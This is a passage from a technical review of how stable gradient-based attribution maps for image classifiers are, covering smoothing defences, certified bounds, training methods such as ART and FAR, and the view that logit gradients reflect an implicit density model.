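Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest β-smoothing, which computes the map from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU and a β of around 1. The original network still makes the predictions. When they applied β-smoothing to manipulated images, the original maps reappeared. Attackers who know about the defence can target the smoothed map directly, but such attacks worked much less well than attacks on the plain gradient.

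SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection. For a network with a single layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over noise with a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. For deeper networks, they observed only that SmoothGrad and β-smoothing produce similar-looking maps. β-smoothing takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50.

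### Bounds on the direction of the map

Many training methods try to stabilise gradients by penalising the size of the Hessian, which limits how far the gradient moves in Euclidean distance. In 2023, Joo, Jeong and colleagues pointed out in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* that shrinking the last layer's parameters is enough to lower this penalty. If they are all multiplied by 0.01, every gradient and second derivative shrinks a hundredfold. The penalty falls, but the predicted labels and the rescaled maps people look at stay exactly the same.

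Joo and colleagues therefore measure the angle between the two gradients. For a small step of length ε from x to x′, they prove:

½(1 − cos(∇g(x′), ∇g(x))) ≤ ( ε‖H(x)‖ + terms of order ε² ) / ‖∇g(x′)‖

The ratio of Hessian to gradient also limits the principal curvatures. If the Hessian has size 1, the gradient has length 2 and the step is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.05. Shrinking the network's outputs a hundredfold leaves it at 0.05, although the limit on the Euclidean change drops from 0.1 to 0.001.

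The bound holds only for small steps and twice-differentiable functions. ReLU networks fail the second condition. The Hessian of their logits is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would predict almost no change even when there is a kink right beside the input. The bound is also weak wherever the gradient is close to zero.

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, estimate the largest change in attribution that a small perturbation can cause at a particular input x. They assume that the attribution vector φ changes linearly near x. A perturbation of length ε can then move φ by at most T = ξε, where ξ is the largest factor by which the matrix of φ's derivatives stretches any vector. Requiring the label to stay the same doesn't lower this limit when there is one main rival class, because the worst perturbation and its opposite move the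 attribution equally far, and at least one of them keeps the label.

To turn the distance T into an angle, picture the attribution vector as an arrow. The tip of the perturbed arrow lies within T of the original tip, and the angle is largest when the new arrow just grazes the edge of that region:

cos(φ(x), φ(x + δ)) ≥ √(1 − T²/‖φ(x)‖²), provided that T < ‖φ(x)‖

An attribution vector of length 5 that can move by at most 3 keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. If it can move by more than 5, the possible new vectors surround the origin, so the new attribution may point in any direction. The formula is therefore valid only when the possible change is smaller than the attribution's length.

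Wang and Kong tested the distance bound T against millions of attacks. Up to 6.2% of the attacked attributions moved further than T on two collections of small greyscale images, and up to 0.42% did on CIFAR-10. The assumption of linearity therefore usually holds, but T is only an estimate unless a correction is added. The Euclidean tests also used a general-purpose attack, and one aimed at attributions might have moved more of them further than T. The estimate can also be loose, averaging 0.25 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network when the observed change averaged 0.04.

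When the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable. A simple workaround is to multiply the Euclidean bound by the square root of the number of input values, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Because this factor makes the bound loose, Wang and Kong derive a tighter one.

People often look only at which features rank highest, and neither distance nor angle captures this well. If the scores (5, 1.1, 1.0) change to (5, 1.0, 1.1), the vector has moved by just 0.14, but the second most important feature is a different one. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, prove that two features keep their order under any perturbation shorter than this radius:

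(gap between their scores) / (largest difference between their rows of the Hessian nearby)

A gap of 0.3 and a largest difference of 1.5 give a radius of 0.2. The guarantee covers the entire ranking only if the perturbation is shorter than the smallest such radius over all pairs. An image has so many pixels that some pair is almost certain to be nearly tied, so the guaranteed radius for the full ranking is close to zero. Chen and colleagues' training method concentrates on keeping the top features above the rest.

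### Guarantees from averaging

Averaging the map over random changes to the input makes it possible to guarantee stability without assuming that the network is smooth. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the attribution over all points within a distance r of the input. If the input moves by ε, the new average covers a ball of the same size with a different centre. The two averages can differ only because of the parts of the balls that do not overlap:

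change in the average ≤ M × (volume of the parts not shared) / (volume of one ball)

Here M is the greatest length an attribution vector can have. Once ε reaches 2r, the balls no longer overlap and the guarantee is trivial.

The published theorem then converts this change into an angle, but its proof wrongly assumes that the angle is largest when the change is perpendicular to the attribution. A change of the same size that also shortens the attribution turns it further. Correcting the error recovers the formula in the 2023 paper.

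| Possible change, relative to the attribution's length | Cosine guaranteed by the published formula | Cosine actually guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | None |

The difference is slight for small changes but decisive for large ones. Wang and Kong report guaranteed cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet for perturbations of fixed size. All are below 0.71, where the corrected argument gives no guarantee. None of their attacks on MNIST broke the published limits, but this shows only that the attacks did not reach the theoretical worst case.

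The guarantee also weakens long before ε reaches 2r, because balls in high-dimensional spaces overlap very little. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With a radius of 3.5 and a perturbation of 0.5, the two balls share less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of their volume. Wang and Kong calculate that guaranteeing a cosine of 0.9 on ImageNet for a perturbation of 0.5 would require a radius of about 75. That radius corresponds to typical noise of about 0.19 in each number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is within the 10–20% range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended for SmoothGrad.

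Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give guarantees for individual pixels. Their method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and marks the top K% of pixels in each copy's map. A pixel counts as reliably important if it is marked in more than a share τ of the copies, and as reliably unimportant if it is left unmarked in more than that share. All other pixels get no guarantee. The guaranteed pixels keep their status under any perturbation shorter than

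R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10, and with τ = 0.5 it is zero. Because the shares are estimates from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of error, which the user sets in advance.

This approach needs no derivatives and works for any attribution method. Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, neither of which uses the plain input gradient, best balanced stability, localisation and faithfulness. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules, while RISE covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

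Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that some smoothing-based guarantees apply only to a smoothed version of the classifier, which is often less accurate than the original. They also test a different kind of stability by keeping only the features that an explanation selects, adding a few more, and checking whether the prediction stays the same. In one example, a network's prediction is "loggerhead turtle" when it is given only the selected parts of a photograph, but changes to "coral reef" when three more parts are added.

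The measure is the share of random additions that leave the prediction unchanged. About 150 samples are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, for any network. However, even when the share is high, a rare addition can still change the prediction, so the measure offers less protection against a deliberate attack than a worst-case guarantee does.

### Stable maps from ordinary training

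Smoothing changes the explanation, but another approach is to train a network whose plain gradients are stable. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that a large learning rate can do this with almost no extra computation. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, each step of simple gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. Training with a learning rate of 0.01 can therefore settle in a minimum with curvature below 200, but a rate of 0.1 requires curvature below 20. Large learning rates thus steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

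Flatness in the weights can carry over to the inputs because the first layer multiplies the two together. If the output is insensitive to changes in those weights, it is also fairly insensitive to changes in the input, as long as the weights aren't too large. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, on average and approximately, a larger learning rate leads to a smaller top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that the loss is smooth. It also assumes that a certain ratio between the size of each layer's inputs and the size of its weights and gradients, summed over the layers, does not fall as the learning rate rises. The proof depends heavily on this last assumption, which might not hold for every network.

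They tested the idea on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. Sensitivity here is the largest change in the normalised map that an attack achieved, minus a penalty for changing the outputs:

| Training method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
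| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Smoother activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Smoother activations swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Ignoring the penalty, a sensitivity of 0.61 means the gradient turned by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. The penalty on the input gradient is the double backpropagation that Etmann and colleagues used, and it made training about four times slower. The large learning rate matched its stability without slowing training. However, sensitivity varied greatly between images, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers.

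The improvement often did not extend to attributions based on attention weights, which show how much a transformer uses each part of its input. Softmax makes these weights sum to 1, and large learning rates tend to concentrate them on a few parts, so an attacker has more weight to move elsewhere. Replacing softmax with a function that does not normalise the weights restored the improvement in some versions of the network.

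### The objection that smoothing explains a different function

Averaging can make a map stable by removing its information about the input, because with enough noise the average hardly depends on the input. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, bound both sides of this trade-off for SmoothGrad. If the gradient changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each of m input values, the smoothed map differs from the plain gradient by at most Λσ√m on average. As σ increases, this bound grows and their bound on instability shrinks.

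Ye and Farnia define "fidelity" as closeness to the unsmoothed map and "stability" as how little the map changes when the network is trained on different data. They describe this stability as independent of robustness to adversarial changes in the input. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 images and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each network's map. Smoothing increased the overlap between the two pixel sets from 6% to only 12%.

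In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off using other measures. They defined fidelity as the correlation between the scores of a group of features and how much the output falls when those features are removed. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method they tested but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable and had higher fidelity.

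Defenders of smoothing can reply that the plain gradient is also an incomplete description of the network, because it covers only an infinitely small neighbourhood of the input and a user may want to know about a larger one. Ye and Farnia suggest that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a network misclassified an image needs a map close to that network's gradient, whereas someone looking for general patterns in the data needs maps that would change little if the network were retrained.

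This reply works only if the smoothed function still behaves like the network. In experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, replacing the activations in a trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones produced the most stable maps, but the modified network classified no better than chance. Training the network itself to have stable gradients avoids this problem, because the map is then the gradient of the model that makes the predictions.

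### The objection that stability tests blame the method for the model

Kiourti and colleagues also question which inputs a stability test should compare. Two images that look alike to a person can still produce quite different outputs, and good explanations of those outputs should then differ too. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. A test that requires the same map for all of these copies penalises the attribution method for the network's lack of adversarial robustness.

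They propose comparing an image x only with images x′ that are close to it and also have a similar logit for the predicted class y:

|S_y(x) − S_y(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

A method's score is the average distance between the maps of such pairs. To find suitable images, the researchers trained a separate image generator for each original. They compared attribution methods on accurate networks and on deliberately undertrained ones. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for an accurate CIFAR-10 network but fourth for an undertrained one.

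The criticism is fair for tests that ignore the output or check only the label. It does not account for the findings of Dombrowski and colleagues, whose manipulated images had nearly the same outputs as the originals. The new measure also has weaknesses. It averages over generated images, so it can miss the rare image that an attacker would look for. Kiourti and colleagues also chose a large δ, so the measure can count very different outputs as similar. Their examples allow a logit to differ by 5. If the predicted class's logit drops by 5 and the others stay the same, its odds against any rival class fall by a factor of about 148.

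For the plain gradient, the method's stability may be inseparable from the model's. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second. The attribution map changes completely between these similar inputs because the function depends on a different feature at each.

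## The view that explanations become stable when they resemble the input

Smoothing and low curvature make attribution maps stable whether or not the maps resemble the input. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) argue in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* that resemblance to the input can also produce stability. If two images are almost identical and each closely resembles its own map, the two maps must also resemble each other. Singh and colleagues expressed this idea as an inequality and used it to design a training method called attributional robustness training (ART).

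### The inequality

Let g(x) be the gradient of the correct class's logit, and let δ be any change to the image of length at most ε. The aim is to limit how far the gradient can move. The derivation starts by subtracting each image from its own gradient:

g(x + δ) − g(x) = [g(x + δ) − (x + δ)] − [g(x) − x] + δ

The two sides are equal because the added image terms cancel. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

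‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖δ‖

Now let D be the largest distance between gradient and image anywhere within ε of x. The distance at x + δ is at most D, and so is the distance at x, which lies in the same region. Since ‖δ‖ is at most ε, this gives the bound:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2D + ε

If D is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.7. The proof does not require the network to be smooth or locally linear, so it also covers ReLU networks, where the curvature bounds fail because of the kinks. The converse is false, because a linear classifier's gradient is the same for every input, however little it resembles the image.

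### How ART trains a network

ART does not minimise D directly. It uses cosine distance, d(g, x) = 1 − cos(g, x), in a triplet loss, a type of loss known from face recognition. A triplet loss pulls a "positive" example towards an anchor and pushes a "negative" example away from it. In ART the anchor is a perturbed image x̃, the positive is the gradient g_y of the correct class's logit, and the negative is the gradient g_w of the strongest wrong class's logit:

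L_attr = log(1 + exp( d(g_y, x̃) − d(g_w, x̃) ))

If the image has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the correct class's gradient and 0.1 with the other gradient, the distances are 0.4 and 0.9 and the loss is 0.47. Swapping the two gradients raises the loss to 0.97. With a hard margin, the loss would reach zero once the gap between the distances was large enough. ART's soft-margin loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it.

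ART finds x̃ in the same way as adversarial training with a per-pixel limit, except that its three steps raise L_attr instead of the classification loss. This inner maximization looks for the nearby image where the alignment is worst. The program then updates the weights θ on that image:

minimise over θ the average of [ L(x̃, y; θ) + λL_attr(x̃, y; θ) ]

Here L is the usual classification loss and λ is 0.5. Lowering L_attr requires useful second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack, so ART computes L_attr with softplus but keeps ReLU for L.

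The loss differs from the bound in an important way. The bound uses Euclidean distance, so a gradient that points exactly along the image but is a hundred times shorter counts as far away, although its cosine distance is zero. Singh and colleagues connect the two measures through an identity for vectors of length 1:

‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

The bound therefore also applies to gradients and images rescaled to length 1, but it is weak unless the gradient closely resembles the image. Ignoring the tiny change in the image, a cosine of 0.9 between gradient and image throughout the region guarantees a cosine of only about 0.6 between the old and new gradients, and a cosine of 0.5 does not guarantee any similarity between them.

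The negative example makes the loss correspond less closely to the bound, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two cosines. Cosines of 0 and −0.5 give the same loss as 0.6 and 0.1, even though in the first case the correct class's gradient is at right angles to the image.

### Stability under attack

Singh and colleagues tested the maps with an attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to try to alter the Integrated Gradients map without changing the label. Top-k intersection is the percentage of the k highest-scoring pixels that remain in the top k after the attack. Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels and is 100 when the order is unchanged. They used a separate 40-step attack to try to change the predictions.

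| Dataset and training | Top-k intersection | Rank correlation | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 40 | 49 | 95% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 69 | 72 | 87% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, ART | 93 | 92 | 90% | 38% |
| SVHN (house numbers), standard | 60 | 57 | 96% | 0% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 40 | 56 | 93% | 50% |
| SVHN, ART | 61 | 73 | 95% | 44% |
| Flower (17 kinds of flower), standard | 38 | 56 | 94% | 0% |
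| Flower, adversarial | 81 | 84 | 93% | 70% |
| Flower, ART | 80 | 85 | 93% | 33% |

On CIFAR-10, ART produced by far the most stable maps and almost as much adversarial robustness as adversarial training. The robustness does not seem to be an artefact of a weak attack, since accuracy was still 37% after 500 attack steps and 45% under a gradient-free attack. Plain gradient maps also became more stable. Singh and colleagues report a top-k intersection of 14 for standard training, 55 for adversarial training and 76 for ART.

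The ordering changes on the other datasets. On SVHN, adversarial training made the top pixels much less stable than standard training did, and ART barely improved on standard training except in rank correlation. On Flower, ART and adversarial training were practically tied on stability, given that the test set has only 136 images, but ART's accuracy under attack was less than half that of adversarial training.

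Singh and colleagues also found that adversarial robustness rose while stability fell when they combined the two methods on CIFAR-10. Adding the classification loss to the inner maximization raised accuracy under attack from 38% to 52% but lowered top-k intersection from 93 to 74.

A later comparison was less favourable to ART. In *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, Wang and Kong (2022) implemented ART themselves and attacked the maps for 200 steps instead of 50. On CIFAR-10, ART had a lower top-k intersection than adversarial training (70 against 72) but a higher rank correlation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, ART scored below even standard training. Wang and Kong used a different network and counted the top 1,000 pixels on CIFAR-10, where Singh and colleagues had counted 100, so the results do not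 directly contradict each other, but they suggest that ART's large lead depends on the setup.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that top-k intersection treats a highlight that moves by one pixel as a complete loss, so random noise can look as damaging as a deliberate attack. When they instead counted a top pixel as preserved if it was in or next to the other map's top pixels, the score for standard networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rose from about 40% to over 90%. Part of the rise may be automatic, because the neighbourhoods of 100 well-spaced pixels cover an entire MNIST image. Even so, a low top-k score for standard training does not prove that the map moved to a different part of the picture.

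### Finding the bird

Singh and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They trained networks on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, using only the species labels. They then drew a box around the bright area of each gradient map and counted it as correct if the area it shared with a box drawn by a person was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Correct boxes from gradient maps | Correct boxes from class activation maps | Species accuracy |
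|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 60% | 81% |
| Adversarial | 67% | 55% | 70% |
| ART | 83% | 59% | 78% |

ART greatly improved the boxes from gradient maps but not those from class activation maps, which are built from the features in a network's last convolutional layer. The benefit therefore did not extend to every way of explaining the same network. The gradient boxes also improved much less with another architecture, VGG, from 73% to 77%.

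A correct box shows that the map covers the bird, but the network may not have used the whole bird. It could recognise a species by its beak and still have a gradient that training has spread over the body.

### What explains the gains

ART's results show that the method can work, but not that it works because of the bound. The best evidence comes from Singh and colleagues' own comparison of training objectives on CIFAR-10:

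| What training minimised | Top-k intersection | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient (Euclidean) | 75 | 15% |
| Distance between gradient and image (Euclidean), as in the bound | 68 | 17% |
| Distance between gradient and image (cosine) | 91 | 36% |
| ART's triplet loss with the least likely class as the negative | 91 | 38% |
| ART's triplet loss | 93 | 38% |

Minimising the bound directly gave the least stable maps of the five, slightly worse than those from adversarial training, which suggests that the bound is not the reason for the success. Switching to cosine distance added 23 points, while the triplet loss added only two more. Singh and colleagues believe that cosine distance helps because gradients and images differ so much in scale.

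Wang and Kong offer a related explanation, that the ranking of pixels depends more on the attribution vector's direction than on its length. They prove, under restrictive assumptions, that a higher cosine similarity between two attribution vectors means a higher expected rank correlation. This suggests comparing against a loss that keeps the gradient's direction steady without referring to the image, which the table does not include.

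Wang and Kong trained networks with a similar loss, which penalises the angle between the Integrated Gradients maps of an image and its perturbed copy. On CIFAR-10 it raised the top-k intersection of adversarial training from 72 to 73, and of TRADES, a variant, from 78 to 80. The gains are small, but both results beat the 70 that ART achieved in the same tests, so explanations did not need to resemble the image to be this stable.

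The proof does not require the gradient to resemble the input in particular. Every step still works if the target is the image's photographic negative. If the target is a single fixed picture for all inputs, the bound improves to 2D, because that picture does not change when the input does. A network trained to give every input a gradient that looks like the same teapot would have very stable but useless explanations. Choosing the input as the target therefore needs a separate justification, such as the observation that robust networks tend to have gradients that look like their inputs.

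Besides changing the likeness between gradient and image, ART trains the classifier on perturbed images, as adversarial training does, and this could stabilise the maps by itself. A direct test would measure both sides of the inequality in many trained networks and check whether they decrease together.

### The objection to comparing gradients with inputs

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, object that ART ties the explanation to the raw values of the input. A pixel with the value 0 adds nothing to the inner product of image and gradient, so they argue that ART gives the network no target at that pixel. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black and so have the value 0, which would explain why ART did poorly on MNIST in their tests.

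Cosine similarity divides by the length of the gradient, so the gradient at black pixels still affects it. For the image (0, 1), where the first pixel is black, the gradient (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8, and changing the 3 to 0 raises it to 1. ART therefore pushes the correct class's gradient at black pixels toward zero. This is arguably worse than having no target there, because the loss penalizes gradients that mark a missing stroke as evidence.

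The target also depends on how the pixels are encoded, as Etmann and colleagues had warned about alignment. Take a picture with one black and one white pixel, and a gradient in the direction (−1, 1):

| Values for black and white | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 |
| −1 and 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.55 |

The picture and the gradient's direction are the same in every row. When Ivankay and colleagues encoded MNIST from −1 to 1, ART's top-k intersection rose only from 52 to 58, so changing the encoding did not solve the problem. They add that multiplying inputs by gradients makes little sense for text or for categories such as a person's occupation.

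Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, argue that ART also fails on photographs where the object is darker than its surroundings or something else is bright, because making the attribution resemble the image then shifts it away from the object. Balasubramanian is also one of ART's developers. The 2020 paper's alternative concentrates the correct class's attribution on a few pixels, spreads the strongest wrong class's attribution evenly, and penalises changes in attribution most at high-scoring pixels. It reached a top-k intersection of 95.5 on Flower, compared with ART's 79.8, but the two were about equal on traffic signs.

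Ivankay and colleagues' own remedy is a general framework, FAR, which compares attribution maps with each other and leaves the image out:

minimise over θ the average of [ L(x, y; θ) + λ · max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of dist(φ(x̃), φ_target(x)) ]

The attribution method φ and the measure of difference can be almost any smooth functions. The target is normally the map of the unaltered image, but it could be a map drawn by an expert. Ivankay and colleagues show that ART fits this framework, but only by treating the pixel-by-pixel alignment scores as the attribution map and dropping the target.

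They tested two versions, both of which use Integrated Gradients and measure difference by Pearson correlation. AAT trains for stable maps and ordinary accuracy. AdvAAT moves the classification loss inside the maximum, so it also trains for robust predictions. The table gives the top-k intersection:

| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial training | ART | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43 | 52 | 52 | 76 | 77 |
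| Fashion-MNIST | 43 | 71 | 48 | 80 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17 | 66 | 93 | 86 | 90 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 8 | 81 | 92 | 91 | 90 |

ART matched or outperformed the new methods on colour photographs but did much worse on the mostly black images, as the objection predicts. Its CIFAR-10 figure comes from Singh and colleagues' paper, so the comparison on that dataset is only approximate. FAR's AAT method reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 74%.

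Small differences in such tables may not mean much. When Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of random starting weights, the top-k intersection of the plain gradient ranged from 11 to 40 under adversarial training, although accuracy hardly varied. Under AAT, the intersection ranged from 30 to 39.

On CIFAR-10, AAT's maps kept 86% of their top pixels under attack, but an attack on the predictions reduced accuracy to 0.4%. Singh and colleagues prove that a complete attribution vector must change at least as much as the output does. But Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so the pattern on the map can stay the same while the logit it explains falls sharply.

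## The view that gradients need not describe the decision

ART trains on the gradients of single logits, and most attribution maps show such a gradient. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue that the gradient of a single logit can be made to look like anything without changing the classifier's decisions. A gradient that traces the outline of a bird would then be weak evidence of how the network recognised the bird. Other researchers have found attribution methods whose maps resemble the photograph even when the network's weights are random.

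### The same probabilities with different gradients

The first objection rests on a property of softmax. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit:

e^(Sᵢ(x) + g(x)) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ(x) + g(x)) = e^(Sᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ(x)) = pᵢ(x)

The factor e^(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Every class keeps its probability at every input, and the labels, the training loss and the decision boundary stay the same. The gradients of the logits do change:

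∇(Sᵢ + g)(x) = ∇Sᵢ(x) + ∇g(x)

Since g can be any differentiable function, its gradient at a given input can be any vector, and so can the gradient of the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

Take a classifier with the logits 3a + 4b and 0, where (a, b) is the input, and look at the input (2, 1). The table shows what happens when each of two functions is added to both logits:

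| At the input (2, 1) | Original | After adding −2a − 6b | After adding a − 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First logit | 3a + 4b = 10 | a − 2b = 0 | 4a + 2b = 10 |
| Second logit | 0 | −2a − 6b = −10 | a − 2b = 0 |
| Score difference | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of the first class | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| Robustness | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Binarized alignment, α† | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (3, 4) | (1, −2) | (4, 2) |
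| Input alignment, α | 2 | 0 | 2.24 |

A user could not tell the three classifiers apart. Yet the gradient of the first logit is perpendicular to the input in one version and parallel to it in another, so their alignments are the lowest and highest possible. Robustness and binarized alignment are the same in all three, because both depend only on the difference between the logits, where g cancels.

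This objection therefore applies to single logits but not to score differences. It does not affect Etmann and colleagues' theorem that uses α†. Their version for α remains true, but only because its direction term rises from 0 to 3.8 in the middle column.

The same trick works for all inputs at once. Let g(x) be ½‖x‖² minus the largest logit at x. Adding g(x) to every logit makes the predicted class's logit ½‖x‖², whose gradient is x. Away from the decision boundary, the gradient map of every image is therefore an exact copy of the image, however fragile the classifier is. The distance between gradient and image that ART's inequality relies on is then zero at every correctly classified image, without any retraining.

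Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They increased every logit by ten times the total activation in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer. They then used Grad-CAM, which weights the features in a late convolutional layer by the gradient of a class's score. Grad-CAM marked the football in a photograph when applied to the original network, but when applied to the altered one it marked the top-left corner, and did the same for the class "maze". Maps computed from the softmax probabilities did not change.

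Further training would not repair the altered network, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added term is zero. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could place such a model in a public repository, where its outputs would not reveal the change.

These constructions prove that a logit gradient can be uninformative, but not that it is uninformative in the networks people use. Gradients have structure in ordinary networks, and a great deal of it in robust ones. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why this structure appears, given that the usual loss does not require it.

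### Logits as a model of the data

Their answer treats the classifier as if it also described how likely each image is. Suppose that the joint probability density of an image x and a class i is

p(x, i) = e^(Sᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal to 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the probability of class i for a given image, and the result is exactly softmax. The logits can therefore serve as unnormalized log-densities. If all classes are equally common, the density of images within class i is proportional to e^(Sᵢ(x)), and

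∇ log p(x | i) = ∇Sᵢ(x)

Z disappears because it does not depend on x. Statisticians call the gradient of a log-density the score, which is unrelated to a classifier's score for a class. This gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class under the model's density. Srinivas and Fleuret call this density the implicit density model, since nobody trained the network to model it.

A rearrangement of the softmax formula shows how much of a logit depends on this model:

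Sᵢ(x) = log pᵢ(x) + log Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ(x))

The first term concerns the decision. The second is, up to a constant, the log-density of the image regardless of its class, and adding g to all the logits changes only this term. In the original version of the example, the gradient of the first term is only about (0.00014, 0.00018), because the classifier already gives its chosen class a probability of 99.995%, which can hardly rise. Nearly all of the gradient (3, 4) comes from the second term. The second term's gradient may still point in a useful direction, as it does here, but the classifier's probabilities do not determine it.

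The hypothesis is that gradients look structured when the implicit density is close to the true density of images in each class. If so, a gradient could outline a bird because the network has learned what birds look like, whether or not its decision depends on the whole outline.

### Improving and spoiling the implicit density

To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks whose implicit density fitted the data better or worse than usual. For a better fit they used score matching, which aims to minimise the average of

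½‖∇Sᵢ(x) − ∇ log p_data(x | i)‖²

Nobody knows the true density p_data, but Aapo Hyvärinen showed in 2005 that minimising this is equivalent to minimising the average of

trace(∇²Sᵢ(x)) + ½‖∇Sᵢ(x)‖²

The trace is the sum of the logit's second derivatives, one for each input feature. Computing it for an image is slow, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it from the change in the logit when they added a little random noise v of standard deviation σ:

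trace(∇²Sᵢ(x)) ≈ (2/σ²) × average of [ Sᵢ(x + v) − Sᵢ(x) ]

Lowering the trace makes the logit fall when noise is added to an image, so real images lie near peaks of the density. A small extra penalty keeps the trace from falling without bound. Anti-score-matching makes the fit worse by raising the trace up to a limit.

They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. To judge the implicit densities, they started from random pixels and changed them step by step to raise the logit of a chosen class. They then checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised that class in the resulting pictures.

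| Training | Test accuracy | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty produced the maps that looked most like the pictured objects, and networks trained with anti-score-matching produced the noisiest maps. Srinivas and Fleuret also set the pixels with the lowest gradient scores to the image's mean pixel value and measured accuracy. The networks with better densities kept more of their accuracy, which suggests that their gradients were better at finding pixels that did not matter.

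A network that copes well with altered pixels could pass this test without having a better map. The study therefore used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove for the standard network alone. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports the view that such gradients contain information about the images, since they came from networks that did not make the decisions being tested. It also means that doing well in a pixel-removal test does not prove that a map describes how a particular network decides.

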